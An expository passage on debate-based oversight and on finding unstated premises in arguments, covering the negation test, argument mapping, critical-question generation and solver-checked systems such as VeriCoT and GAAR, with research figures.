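The judge in the tree problem failed to notice a false premise but could check it easily once the critic had named it, so it needed someone to raise the objection. The judge that imagined a special rule for *n* = 0 didn't check that rule even after the critic had told it exactly where to look. It needed to open the code, or to have somebody make it do so.

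Most of the evidence that debate helps judges comes from tests of how well they check objections raised by someone else. The programming experiments compare judges who are given an objection with judges who are not, and the best results come from judges who test what the critic says. The detective stories come closer to testing whether judges notice flaws themselves, because the opponent's speeches never mentioned the fallacies, and people did poorly. A judge's ability to check objections therefore does not show how many flaws it would have found alone, or how many remain after the debate.

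An objection might make a judge less likely to notice other problems. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% of cases when it saw only the proposed answer, but in only 16% when it also saw the critic's first message. If people react the same way, a critic who raises one gap may discourage the judge from looking for a second.

An experimenter could separate the two abilities by giving three groups of judges the release argument and the 400 test files, and asking them to write down what the argument takes for granted. The first group would get no objection. The second would get Bob's objection that no test has two people saving at once. The third would get a false objection, for instance that no test covers a lost network connection, when test 88 does. The first group's answers would show how often judges notice the gap on their own. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether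 judges check an objection or merely believe it, and the written answers from both would show whether being given one objection stopped them from thinking of others.

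## Procedures for listing assumptions

People often miss an argument's unstated assumptions even when they read it attentively. Logicians, teachers and intelligence agencies have therefore devised procedures that give readers specific steps to follow. Of the four procedures below, only argument mapping has much evidence that learning it improves people's reasoning.

### The negation test

To apply the *negation test*, a reader picks a proposition that the argument may depend on, supposes that it is false, and asks whether the stated premises would still support the conclusion. If they wouldn't, the argument needs that proposition. Guides to the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American entrance exam, teach the test under this name, as in LSAT Blog's *Negation and Necessary Assumption Questions* (2012). For the release argument, it might go like this:

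1. Pick a candidate, such as "The team ran the tests on the version it is about to release."
2. Deny it. The team ran the tests on last month's version.
3. Ask what the 400 passes now show about the new version. They show very little, so the argument needs the candidate.

The denial should be no stronger than necessary. For example, the denial of "the tests cover everything that can go wrong" should be "the tests miss something", not "the tests cover nothing".

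Someone might argue that a program is safe to release because it passed all 400 of its tests. This argument needs the premise that the team tested the right version, but that premise isn't sufficient, because the tests may never have had two people save at once. The premise "Any program that passes all its tests is safe to release" would complete the argument, but it isn't necessary. A badly tested video game could make it false even if these 400 tests are excellent. The negation test identifies necessary premises, so a reader who uses it to find one missing premise and then stops may leave most of the gap in the argument open.

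Stephen Norris and Robert Ennis advised teachers not to ask for necessary assumptions. They thought no significant assumption is strictly necessary, because an arguer can always rely on a narrower claim instead. Plumer, in *Necessary Assumptions* (1999), replies that people must treat similar cases alike. If the person making the release argument mentions nothing special about this version, they can't claim it is safe while denying that every version that passes the tests is safe. That seems right for a short exam passage, but a real tester usually knows more about the program than the argument includes.

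Some teachers use a stricter test, in which the stated premises and the denial of the candidate must together entail that the conclusion is false. The premise about coverage fails this test, because a program can be safe even if its tests would have missed some faults. "All 400 tests pass if and only if the program is safe" satisfies it, but few engineers would believe that, because a misspelt menu can make a safe program fail a test. Miller (2019), in *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions*, proves that except in extreme cases several propositions satisfy the stricter test, even with further conditions added, so the test can't identify the missing premise.

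Plumer, who worked on the LSAT, reports that examiners tried out 288 questions about assumptions on candidates between 1991 and 1996 and found 6% statistically unusable, compared with 5% to 8% for three other kinds of reasoning question. This suggests that questions about necessary assumptions measure reasoning ability about as well as the others do, but it doesn't show that people who apply the negation test judge arguments better.

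### Argument mapping

An *argument map* is a diagram with the conclusion at the top, each premise in its own box, and lines showing what supports what. Premises that support a conclusion only in combination are *co-premises*. *Using computer-aided argument mapping to teach reasoning*, by Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, gives students two rules for finding co-premises that an arguer has left out. The Rabbit Rule, named after the conjuror's trick, requires every significant term in the conclusion to appear in a premise too. The Holding Hands Rule requires every significant term that appears in a premise but not in the conclusion to appear in another premise.

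In one example, someone argues that the painting *Blue Poles* won't appeal to a broad audience, because art must represent the world to have broad appeal. "*Blue Poles*" appears only in the conclusion and "represent the world" only in the premise. The missing premise should contain both terms, which gives "*Blue Poles* doesn't represent the world."

In the release argument, "the program" and "safe to release" appear only in the conclusion, while "400 tests" and "passed" appear only in the premise. The quickest way to connect all four is "If all 400 tests passed, the program is safe to release." This is the associated conditional, which gives the team nothing new to check. Someone who wants a reason for the step has to bring in a new idea, and must then use it twice to satisfy the Holding Hands Rule:

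1. All 400 tests passed.
2. Anything that can go wrong with the program would have made at least one of the 400 tests fail.
3. A program is safe to release if nothing can go wrong with it.
4. So the program is safe to release.

The person drawing the map, not the rules, supplied the idea of something going wrong. But the rules did bring out line 3, which is easy to overlook. Line 3 is false if "go wrong" means only crashing or losing data, because a program can do neither and still show one customer's files to another.

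An argument can obey both rules and still be invalid:

1. Every safe program passes these 400 tests.
2. This program passes these 400 tests.
3. So this program is safe.

Each term appears twice, but both premises could be true of a program that loses data. This is the same mistake as inferring that a man has a fever because he is hot. Reasoning Lab's *Tutorial 2*, which teaches the same rules, warns that following them doesn't guarantee a good argument.

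Davies and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which intensive mapping courses raised scores on critical-thinking tests by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, more than twice the typical gain from a standard critical-thinking course. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would take an average student past about 79% of the original class. The studies tested university students and intelligence analysts before and after a course, and compared their gains with those of other groups or with published averages. Keener students or better teachers could explain part of the difference. Van Gelder, who worked on the meta-analysis, also developed the mapping software Rationale. The meta-analysis measured the effect of whole courses that included a lot of practice, so it can't show how much the two rules contributed.

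### Argumentation schemes and critical questions

Walton's types of argument are called *argumentation schemes*, and each has its own *critical questions*. In an argument from expert opinion, a source is an expert in some field and asserts a claim in that field, so the claim is true. Suppose the manager says, "The AI reviewer says the program is safe to release, so it is." After identifying the scheme, a critic can adapt its six questions to the case:

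| Walton's question | Applied to the AI reviewer |
|---|---|
| How credible is the source as an expert? | How often have its earlier verdicts proved right? |
| Is it an expert in the field of this claim? | Does it know how customers use the program, or only how to read code? |
| What did it say that implies the claim? | Did it write "safe to release" or "no faults found in these files"? |
| Is it personally reliable? | Did it write the program that it is now reviewing? |
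| Do other experts agree? | Do engineers and unrelated models agree? A copy of the same model hardly counts. |
| Does it have evidence? | Did it try the program with two users, or only read the test log? |

Some of these questions reveal an assumption. The manager's argument works only if the reviewer knows the relevant field, so the manager must answer as soon as someone asks whether the reviewer does. Other questions introduce an exception. Reviewers don't usually write the programs they review, so the manager can reasonably ask for some sign that this one did before investigating.

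The same difference appears in the release argument. The question "Do the tests cover shared files?" is about something the argument needed from the start, whereas "Did a contractor delete the failing tests last night?" is about an unusual event that would defeat an otherwise reasonable argument. A critic who insists on validity can add the premise "No contractor deleted any failing tests", but must then add one for every other mishap anyone can imagine.

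The release argument fits the scheme Walton calls argument from ignorance. The scheme runs: we would know the claim if it were true, and we don't know it, so it is false. Here the first premise is "If the program had a dangerous fault, the tests would have shown it." This is the premise about coverage, which the mapping rules couldn't supply. One of the scheme's critical questions is how far the search for evidence has gone, which should lead the manager to check the test files. A manager who mistakes the argument for an appeal to the testers' expertise will ask about their qualifications instead.

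The evidence that critical questions improve judgement is limited. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, cite earlier research in which such questions helped people identify fallacious reasoning, but give no figures. They leave to future work the question of whether seeing automatically generated questions makes people better critical thinkers.

### The Key Assumptions Check

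Intelligence analysts use a procedure called the *Key Assumptions Check*, usually in a group:

1. Write down the current conclusion.
2. List everything, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. For each item, ask why it should be true and when it might not be.
4. Remove items that the conclusion doesn't need, and rate how well the evidence supports the rest.

For the release, the team might rate "We tested the right version" as well supported if the log includes a version number. It would rate "Customers rarely edit the same file at once" as unsupported if nobody had asked any customers.

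The notes *Key Assumptions Check* apply the procedure to the hunt for the Washington sniper. The working theory was that a white man with military training was acting alone and driving a white van. The sniper was a Black man who had an accomplice and used a blue Chevrolet Caprice. According to the notes, a credible eyewitness reported the van, but the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The notes rate "acting alone" as highly likely and "white" as likely, with some risk in ruling out other suspects. Both assumptions were false, and whoever rated them already knew how the case ended. The check would have helped the police remember not to exclude other suspects, but they couldn't have used its ratings to work out which assumptions to doubt most.

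The Key Assumptions Check is one of a group of methods called structured analytic techniques. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications and found that those using such techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, though more careful analysts may simply be more likely to use them. According to notes on the report, only 6 of the 29 CIA assessments in the sample used any of the techniques, and only one used the Key Assumptions Check, which is far too few to show whether the check makes conclusions more accurate. RAND proposed controlled experiments to find out whether the techniques improve analysis.

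Researchers could test the Key Assumptions Check by randomly assigning analysts to use it or not, as Dhami and colleagues (2019) did with 50 intelligence analysts and a different technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The test would use problems that have known answers and a premise that the analysts are likely to overlook.

### Critical questions written by language models

A person can follow any of these procedures and still not think of the right question. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) therefore proposed having language models read an argument and write the questions people should ask before accepting it. The models it tested wrote many questions that weren't critical.

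Calvo Figueras and Agerri then collected 220 passages from real debates, on subjects from politics to airline policy, and almost 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, unhelpful if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and invalid if it could not. In the last trial round the annotators agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

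*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the 2025 Argument Mining workshop that used this dataset. Thirteen teams entered systems that wrote three questions for each of 34 passages. A team's final score was the percentage of its 102 questions that were useful. The best score was 67.6, and the organisers' two simple systems scored 44.1 and 52.9.

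*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which used one model to write candidate questions and another to choose among them. The best version used GPT-4o for both jobs and wrote eight candidates per passage, half of them based on argumentation schemes. Every team that ranked or filtered its candidates reported an improvement. Schemes helped three of the top four teams, but another team found they made the questions rigid and formulaic.

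Common failures were questions that were too general, brought in ideas from outside the passage, rested on bad reasoning, or only tested reading comprehension. Models also repeated themselves. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested 11 models without special preparation, half of the questions from the two Qwen models followed one of two templates, one of which asked what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a similar template but applied it to better claims, and it had the highest average, 56.65. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

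A model could score well without being able to find unstated premises. The question "What evidence shows that all 400 tests passed?" could count as useful, although it challenges the stated premise. The question "Does any test have two people saving at once?" could count as invalid, because the guidelines reject questions that introduce concepts not present in the text. That rule prevents irrelevant questions, but a missing premise often involves something the arguer never mentioned.

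### Deciding where to stop

Whichever procedure people use, they can always add another assumption. Plumer discusses an LSAT passage about identical twins, only one of whom has schizophrenia. Parts of that twin's brain are smaller than the other twin's, and the passage concludes that physical damage to the brain causes schizophrenia. The argument needs the assumption that neither the illness nor its treatment caused the difference in size. It also seems to need the assumption that aliens didn't shrink the brain with a ray gun, since denying this would ruin the argument too. Plumer excludes the ray gun as irrelevant to a scientific argument, and notes that a list of such remote possibilities might never end.

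Argument maps have no natural end. Davies and colleagues advise students to stop at a source of evidence that people will accept without further debate, and to revise the map if they stopped too soon. In the Rationale software, the shading around co-premises fades to white as a reminder that there could be more co-premises.

The competition gives a rough idea of how much a long list can miss. The organisers had lists of about 24 labelled questions for each test passage and first scored entries automatically by matching them to these lists. The winning team scored only 50.0. When the organisers read the unmatched questions themselves, its score rose to 67.6, so about 18 of its 102 questions were useful but not on the lists.

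Since nobody can check everything, a method for listing assumptions also has to rank them. One way is to multiply the chance that an assumption is false by the chance that the program is unsafe if so. Suppose the manager makes these guesses:

| Assumption | Chance it is false | Chance the program is unsafe if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests cover two people saving at once | 30% | 50% | 15% |
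| The team tested the version it will release | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| The log records every failure | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Customers' processors do arithmetic correctly | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% |

The manager should look for a test with two users before worrying about processors. The time each check takes also matters, and checking a version number takes only a minute, so it might as well come first.

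The ranking depends on how accurate the guesses are. An engineer who has always pictured one user at a time might put the first chance at 1% instead of 30%. The product would then fall to 0.5%, below that of the version number, and the engineer might never check that assumption. Language models don't yet offer an easy solution. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri had models label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid without reference questions for comparison, agreement with people was never above 0.1. Choosing the best few questions from a batch is apparently easier, since it helped every team that tried it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to rank assumptions well, because the opponent has little space and wins by attacking the assumption most likely to fail.

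Assumptions at the bottom of the list can also matter in combination, just as a long argument can fail even when each step is almost certain. A trial release to ten customers would partly address this, because it tests many assumptions at once, including some that nobody has listed. If two of those customers share a file, the team may discover the fault even if nobody had thought of it.

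## Recovering unstated premises by machine

A critical question points towards a missing premise without stating it. Researchers have also built programs that try to state the premise. In the easiest version of this task, the program chooses which of two candidate premises the argument relies on.

### Choosing between two candidates

In 2018, Ivan Habernal and colleagues published the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a set of 1,970 arguments from online debates. Each consists of a claim, a reason for it and two candidate premises, which the dataset calls warrants. In one, the writer claims that comment sections have not failed, because comments add a lot to an article and the writer looks forward to reading them. The candidates are:

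1. Comment sections are a welcome distraction from my work.
2. Comment sections always distract me from my work.

The first is correct, and the second would fit better if the writer were claiming that comment sections *have* failed. A program that guesses will be right half the time.

A program can do better than chance without understanding the arguments if correct premises tend to contain different words from incorrect ones. In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao showed that BERT, a leading language model of the time, had scored 77%, close to the score of untrained people, by exploiting cues such as the word "not". They added a copy of each argument with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that each cue appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. The models they tested then did no better than chance.

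Some of the arguments are also odd as tests of logic. In one, the claim is that young people's votes matter, the reason is that all votes matter, and the candidate premises are "Many young people vote" and "Many young people don't vote". The reason already entails the claim, so no premise is missing. The first candidate states what the phrase "young people's votes" already presupposes, that young people vote. The second explains why someone might bother to make the point. Choosing between them means guessing what the writer had in mind.

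### Two models instead of one

*Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid* (Ku, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two copies of a model choose the unstated premise better than one. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the 444 arguments in the original test set. In some debates each copy defended the premise it found more convincing, and in others the researchers assigned each copy a different premise. The copies either took turns or wrote at the same time.

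| Setup | Correct |
|---|---|
| One model | 79.3% |
| Two models, own choice, taking turns | 86.9% |
| Two models, own choice, writing at the same time | 84.5% |
| Two models, assigned premises, taking turns | 69.8% |
| Two models, assigned premises, writing at the same time | 72.1% |

The best setup corrected 49 of the single model's mistakes and introduced 15 new ones. The discussion may have helped the model's copies settle their disagreements correctly, since running the model twice and settling each disagreement with a coin toss would leave its average accuracy unchanged.

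The prompts may also have helped. The debaters had to argue for their choice, while Ku and colleagues did not ask the single model to reason step by step. Writing out reasons could have improved the debaters' choices before they read each other's arguments. Ku and colleagues argue that extra text doesn't explain the gain, because changing the maximum number of rounds made no difference. But a debate ended as soon as the debaters agreed, so a higher maximum would often have added no text.

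The low scores for assigned premises need even more careful interpretation. The debates had no judge, so the two copies had to agree on an answer, and Ku and colleagues counted a debate as an error if they hadn't agreed after ten rounds. Copies that chose their own premises often agreed from the start, but copies with assigned premises always started out opposed. In early trials, they stuck to their premises so persistently that the researchers told them to prioritize consensus in later rounds.

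The 134 errors in the turn-taking debates with assigned premises therefore mix two kinds of failure. In some, the copy defending the weaker premise persuaded the other to accept it, as one published transcript shows. In others, the copy with the correct premise may have defended it for ten rounds and still been counted as wrong. The second outcome is not a problem when debate is used for oversight, because a judge makes the decision. The published scores do not separate the two, so they are weak evidence against assigning sides in oversight debates.

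### The task in logic

Outside a dataset, nobody supplies the candidates. Let *P* be the stated premises and *C* the conclusion. A program must find an additional premise *D* that meets two conditions:

- *P* and *D* are consistent, which means that they could both be true.
- *P* and *D* together entail *C*.

Logicians call this kind of search *abduction*. The first condition is necessary because contradictory premises entail any conclusion. Without it, a program could complete the release argument by adding "Some of the 400 tests failed."

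These conditions are still very easy to meet, since the associated conditional, "if *P* then *C*", meets both unless the stated premises contradict the conclusion. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) introduce the task with the argument that you should take an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain. They add the premise "If the forecast predicts rain, you should take an umbrella", which is the associated conditional.

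Older programs searched for *D* in a store of logical formulas that somebody had to write beforehand. Newer ones ask a language model to propose *D*, then translate everything into logic and pass it to a *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To check that a conclusion follows, the solver assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction. The release argument needs only two basic statements:

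- *T*: All 400 tests passed.
- *F*: Something will go wrong in use.

The stated premise is *T*, the coverage premise is "if *F*, then not *T*", and the conclusion is "not *F*". The solver assumes *F*. The coverage premise then gives "not *T*", which contradicts *T*, so the conclusion follows.

### VeriCoT and Charlie's age

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Its system, VeriCoT, translates the steps into logic one at a time, in order. If a step contradicts what the system has already accepted, the system reports this. If the step follows, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it prompts a language model for premises that would support the step, drawn either from the documents supplied with the question or from common sense. It discards any premises that conflict with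 what it has accepted, then uses the solver to check whether the step now follows. If it still doesn't, the system labels the step "ungrounded".

Their example is about a boy called Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document says that children qualify for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023, and the model reasons as follows:

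1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
4. So Charlie qualifies in 2023.

Line 1 comes from the question. Line 2 doesn't follow from line 1, because nothing yet connects a person's age with a year of birth. VeriCoT therefore adds a premise from common sense:

age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*)

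Under this premise, a person's age in any year is at most that year minus the year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, line 2 now follows. Line 3 follows from the document, whose rule is more generous, and line 4 follows from the rest.

Feng and colleagues add that if the model had written "Charlie is at most 15", VeriCoT would report a contradiction with the premise about age. That is a mistake. The premise sets only an upper limit, and a boy of 14 is both at most 15 and at most 18. To get a contradiction, the system also needs a lower limit:

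age(*x*, *y*) ≥ *y* − birthYear(*x*) − 1

This makes Charlie at least 17 in 2023, which rules out 15. People who know how birthdays work add this premise without noticing, and the researchers apparently did too.

With only the upper limit on age, the claim that Charlie is at most 15 neither follows from the existing premises nor contradicts them, so VeriCoT would prompt the language model for another premise. Suppose the model proposed that a person's age is at most the year minus the year of birth, minus three. This is absurd, but it is consistent with the upper limit and entails that Charlie is at most 15, so the solver would accept the step. The chain would still reach the right answer, since a boy of 15 also qualifies.

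VeriCoT guards against such premises by using a language model a second time, to judge whether each premise is acceptable or really comes from the document. A model would probably reject the strange rule about ages. But the user is then relying on a model's opinion, with no help from the solver.

### What passing the check predicts

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three sets of questions: ProofWriter (artificial puzzles about facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts), and SARA (questions about American tax law). They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, for the language tasks. They measured how many reasoning chains passed and what share of those ended in the right answer, which they call precision.

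| Questions | Right answers overall | Chains that passed | Precision | Chains that passed without premise generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 2.9% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 0.6% |

The last column shows the results when the generation of missing premises was switched off. Almost no chains passed without this step. For tax law, 0.6% is about two of 367 chains, too few for the 50% precision to be meaningful.

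Some of these gaps exist only for a solver, so they don't show that nearly all written reasoning has gaps. In one ProofWriter puzzle, an added premise states that a mouse and a tiger are different animals. No reader needs to be told that, but a solver allows two names to refer to the same thing unless a formula rules it out. The model that judged the premises also rated 19% to 23% of those from common sense as unnecessary for the step they were meant to support.

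Passing the check is a strong sign of a right answer on ProofWriter, where the puzzle supplies nearly everything a proof needs. It is a much weaker sign on the other two sets. Only about 86 BioASQ chains passed, and chance could easily produce a three-point difference in a group that small. The tax-law figure comes from about 56 chains. False premises are also most likely to be introduced when a question depends on knowledge of the world.

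The contradictions VeriCoT finds may be more valuable than its passes. One BioASQ question asks whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The model wrote that these pores let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and later that large therapeutic molecules can pass through them. A reader could easily miss the conflict because the model never stated how heavy those molecules are. VeriCoT added the premise that they weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found the contradiction. The added premise might be wrong, but it showed that the molecules' weight was worth checking.

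When a chain of reasoning fails the check, VeriCoT can return its findings to the model and ask for a revision. On ProofWriter, this raised the share of chains that passed from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of right answers fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, passes also rose while accuracy hardly changed. Revision produced more reasoning that passes the check, which helps readers follow an argument, but it did not noticeably improve the model's answers.

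*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes its chain of reasoning. The model must state the background assumptions behind each step, and a solver tests the step before the model continues. If the step scores too low, the model goes back and tries again. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy over eight sets of questions from 70.7% to 78.5%. On one of them, LogiQA, the share of steps that failed the check dropped from 46.3% to 16.1%, but accuracy also dropped, from 61.9% to 54.6%. Steps can follow from their stated assumptions and still lead to a wrong answer if those assumptions are wrong.

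### Reconstructing a whole argument

A model's chain of thought at least arrives in steps. A newspaper column mixes reasons with jokes, repetition and background, and often contains a fallacy. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system for such texts called Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction, or GAAR. It works in a loop:

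1. A language model looks for fallacies. An argument with a formal fallacy, such as inferring that a man has a fever because he is hot, should stay invalid when rewritten.
2. The model rewrites the argument as a list of premises, stated and unstated, and a conclusion.
3. It translates the list into logic.
4. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows and deletes any premise that no proof uses. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the system returns to step 2. Arguments with formal fallacies skip this check.
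5. The model translates the formulas back into English.
6. A model acting as judge compares the result with the original text. If it objects, the system returns to step 2.

Translating the formula back into English lets the judge read what the solver checked, which can differ from the original sentence.

The judge applies three tests. *Accuracy* means the premises match what the arguer meant. Turning "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" into "All medicines reduce cold symptoms" fails this test. *Completeness* means no essential premise is missing, and *parsimony* means there are no unnecessary ones, such as rhetorical remarks or restatements.

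Ryu and colleagues follow one argument through the loop. Its author says that we allow contraception, that abortion likewise prevents the development of a potential human being, and that the comparison is even closer for the morning-after pill, so we should allow abortion too. GAAR's first version supplied a general principle, that if two practices both prevent the development of a potential human being and we allow one, we should allow the other. The judge objected that this would also cover celibacy, which the author clearly didn't have in mind. The second version therefore supplied these two premises:

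- If contraception and abortion both prevent the development of a potential human being, they are relevantly similar in that respect.
- If they are relevantly similar in that respect and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion.

GAAR's judge accepted this version, although its two premises together amount to little more than "if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion". The general principle was easier to test. Compulsory sterilisation also prevents the development of potential human beings, and most people who accept contraception would not allow it. This case refutes the general principle but not the narrower premises, which cover only contraception and abortion. The judge's decision in effect favoured the view of Govier, who doubted that arguers accept such broad principles, over that of Hitchcock, who wanted a premise that parallel cases could refute.

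The solver also deleted the remark about the morning-after pill because the proof didn't need it, and the remark never reappeared. The author had plainly offered it as support. A closer comparison can strengthen an argument by analogy, but a solver gives no weight to premises that a proof doesn't need.

GAAR's reconstructions were always valid, since its loop normally continues until they pass the solver's check. GPT-5.2, prompted directly at its highest reasoning setting, produced valid reconstructions 80.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the two nearly equal in faithfulness to the original text, preferring GPT-5.2's version in 48.8% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote GAAR's reconstructions, so it might favour its own style. A human expert checked a sample of its preferences and found 89.5% correct.

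### Where the 41% comes from

Ryu and colleagues ran GAAR on 3,175 arguments to make a dataset called Arguinas. On average, a reconstruction has about eight premises, 40.9% of which are unstated. Some of that share is a product of the method itself, so it doesn't measure only how much people and models leave out when they argue.

Many everyday arguments only make their conclusions probable. GAAR makes such arguments valid by adding a connecting premise of the form "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which counts as unstated. If every argument had one such premise, these would make up about 12% of all premises, since the average argument has 8.15. An argument that reaches its conclusion in several stages might need one for each stage. In the argument about contraception, two of the five final premises (40%) are unstated, and both are connecting premises.

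The differences between sources point the same way. Multiplying the average number of premises by the average unstated share gives a rough count of unstated premises per argument:

| Source of the arguments | Average words | Premises | Unstated share | Unstated premises (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debating handbook, 1950 | 43 | 5.6 | 47.4% | 2.7 |
| Debating handbook, 2010 | 84 | 5.8 | 52.0% | 3.0 |
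| Procon.org | 178 | 6.5 | 45.4% | 2.9 |
| New York Times debates | 398 | 8.1 | 41.7% | 3.4 |
| Persuasive texts by people and Claude | 252 | 8.5 | 40.4% | 3.4 |
| Texts by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 333 | 9.1 | 37.9% | 3.5 |
| Fallacious texts by GPT-5.2 | 296 | 8.4 | 35.7% | 3.0 |

The number of unstated premises GAAR adds hardly changes. It adds only about one more to the New York Times texts than to those in the 1950 handbook, though the New York Times texts are about nine times as long. Ryu and colleagues conclude from the lower percentages that models argue more directly than people do, but the counts suggest that models leave roughly as much unstated and state more reasons. The counts would also look like this if GAAR added about three premises to almost any argument, because a typical argument needs about that many to be valid.

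To find out how much of the 41% is connecting premises, someone would have to separate the unstated premises that only link the other premises to the conclusion from those that make a new claim about the world. Only the second kind gives a critic something new to check.

Ryu and colleagues also used Arguinas to train small models. On the 2018 task of choosing between two premises, a model with four billion parameters scored 86.5% after training on that task alone and 90.8% when it first learned to reconstruct arguments. Training first on free-form analyses of the same arguments raised the score almost as much, to 90.2%, so the formal structure may not have contributed much here. All three scores beat or nearly matched those of the best debates of Ku and colleagues. However, these models trained on the dataset's own examples and could have learned its word cues from them.

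Training on fallacious arguments lowered scores on a group of four tasks, including recovering unstated premises, so the researchers left those arguments out. They think the scores fell because the tasks contain few fallacies. A model meant to catch bad arguments would need a different test.

### A system without a solver

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, ask a language model for the missing premises but do not use a solver to check that the conclusion follows. Their system divides a text into premises and conclusions, diagrams which supports which, and then asks about each link in turn.

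In their example, someone argues that a teacher will have to pass every student because any student who failed would leave, the college's board doesn't want to lose the fees, and the director has said that finances are the absolute priority. The system adds the premises that the board will act to stop students from failing, for instance by putting pressure on staff, and that the teacher has to do what the board wants. The second premise lets a critic ask whether the college's rules protect teachers' decisions about grades, a question the original text doesn't hint at.

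Pirozelli and colleagues warn that their system may also add trivial or self-evident statements, which somebody then has to filter out. The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the additions are enough to complete the argument. But a person who wants to know what to doubt may learn more from one incomplete suggestion about the teacher's independence than from a complete proof that relies on connecting premises.

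### Longer chains of premises

In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit*, Feng and Hunter ask whether several small premises connect a reason to a claim better than one does. They had the language model DeepSeek v3.2 write one, two or three short statements linking the two. A second program turned each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, and a third turned the graph into logic. A solver then checked whether the claim followed.

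Exact logic would fail on most ordinary sentences, because people use different words for the same thing. Feng and Hunter therefore let the system treat two statements as the same if a measure of their similarity in meaning is high enough. For example, "A tiger is walking" and "A tiger is moving" score 0.85 on a scale where 1 is identical. With a threshold of 0.6, the solver can derive one from the other without a premise that walking is a kind of moving. This removes the need for many trivial premises, but a loose match can also hide the assumption someone is looking for, since "The program passed its tests" and "The program works" might well count as similar.

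For each of 250 arguments from the 2018 dataset, the system had to recognise that the claim followed. It did so for 27.6% of them with no added premise and 29.2% with the correct premise from the dataset. With premises from DeepSeek, it did so for 48.0% with one statement, 49.6% with two and 56.0% with three. Results on a second dataset, of short stories with a missing event, showed the same pattern, rising from 49.6% with nothing added to 71.6% with three statements.

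The dataset's correct premise, which people wrote and checked, helped in only four of the 250 arguments. This doesn't make it a bad premise, because people choose premises that make sense to other people, while this system needs statements that resemble parts of the claim. DeepSeek was given the claim when it wrote its statements, and more statements also give the system more to match. As a control, DeepSeek wrote chains leading away from each claim, and the system didn't simply accept those as well. Feng and Hunter note that their test compares fixed candidates and doesn't measure how well a model finds premises without such limits.

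The translation into graphs also loses verb tense, which matters a lot to a manager deciding on a release. "The program lost data" and "The program will lose data" look the same in the graphs.

Feng and Hunter's second paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), uses 420 pairs of statements from a collection of short argumentative texts. The first statement supports the second in a third of the pairs, attacks it in another third, and is unrelated to it in the rest. Without added premises, the system identified the relation correctly in 42.6% of the pairs. Adding one premise raised this to about 51%, and adding four raised it to 55.5%. With more than four, it fell slightly.

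These figures are less impressive than they look, because DeepSeek had the correct relation when it wrote the premises. Its instructions were to show why one statement supports or attacks the other, and it wrote nothing for unrelated pairs. Even with this help, the system was wrong on over four pairs in ten. The experiment measures whether the system can recognise a relation that the premises were written to demonstrate, so it tests the translation and the solver more than the ability to find the premise behind an argument whose merits nobody has yet judged.

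One of their pairs also shows that a longer chain can add claims the speaker may not have meant. Someone says that landfills are bad for handling rubbish because they produce a lot of odour, and may mean only that landfills stink. The single added premise is that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is probably close to what the speaker meant. In the longer chain, odour indicates poor decomposition, decomposition releases harmful gases, the gases pollute the air, the pollution harms people's health, and health hazards show inadequate waste management.

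Each extra statement also adds something that could be false. A critic who refuted DeepSeek's claim about harmful gases would not have refuted the speaker's complaint about the smell.

### What the solver certifies

A solver accepts a reconstruction when it proves that the formula for the conclusion follows from the formulas for the premises. If the translation into formulas is good, the added premise *D* is enough to complete the argument. Feng and colleagues point out that VeriCoT's proof can't guarantee that the premises are correct, and that VeriCoT could list "The sky is purple" as a premise that the reasoning requires.

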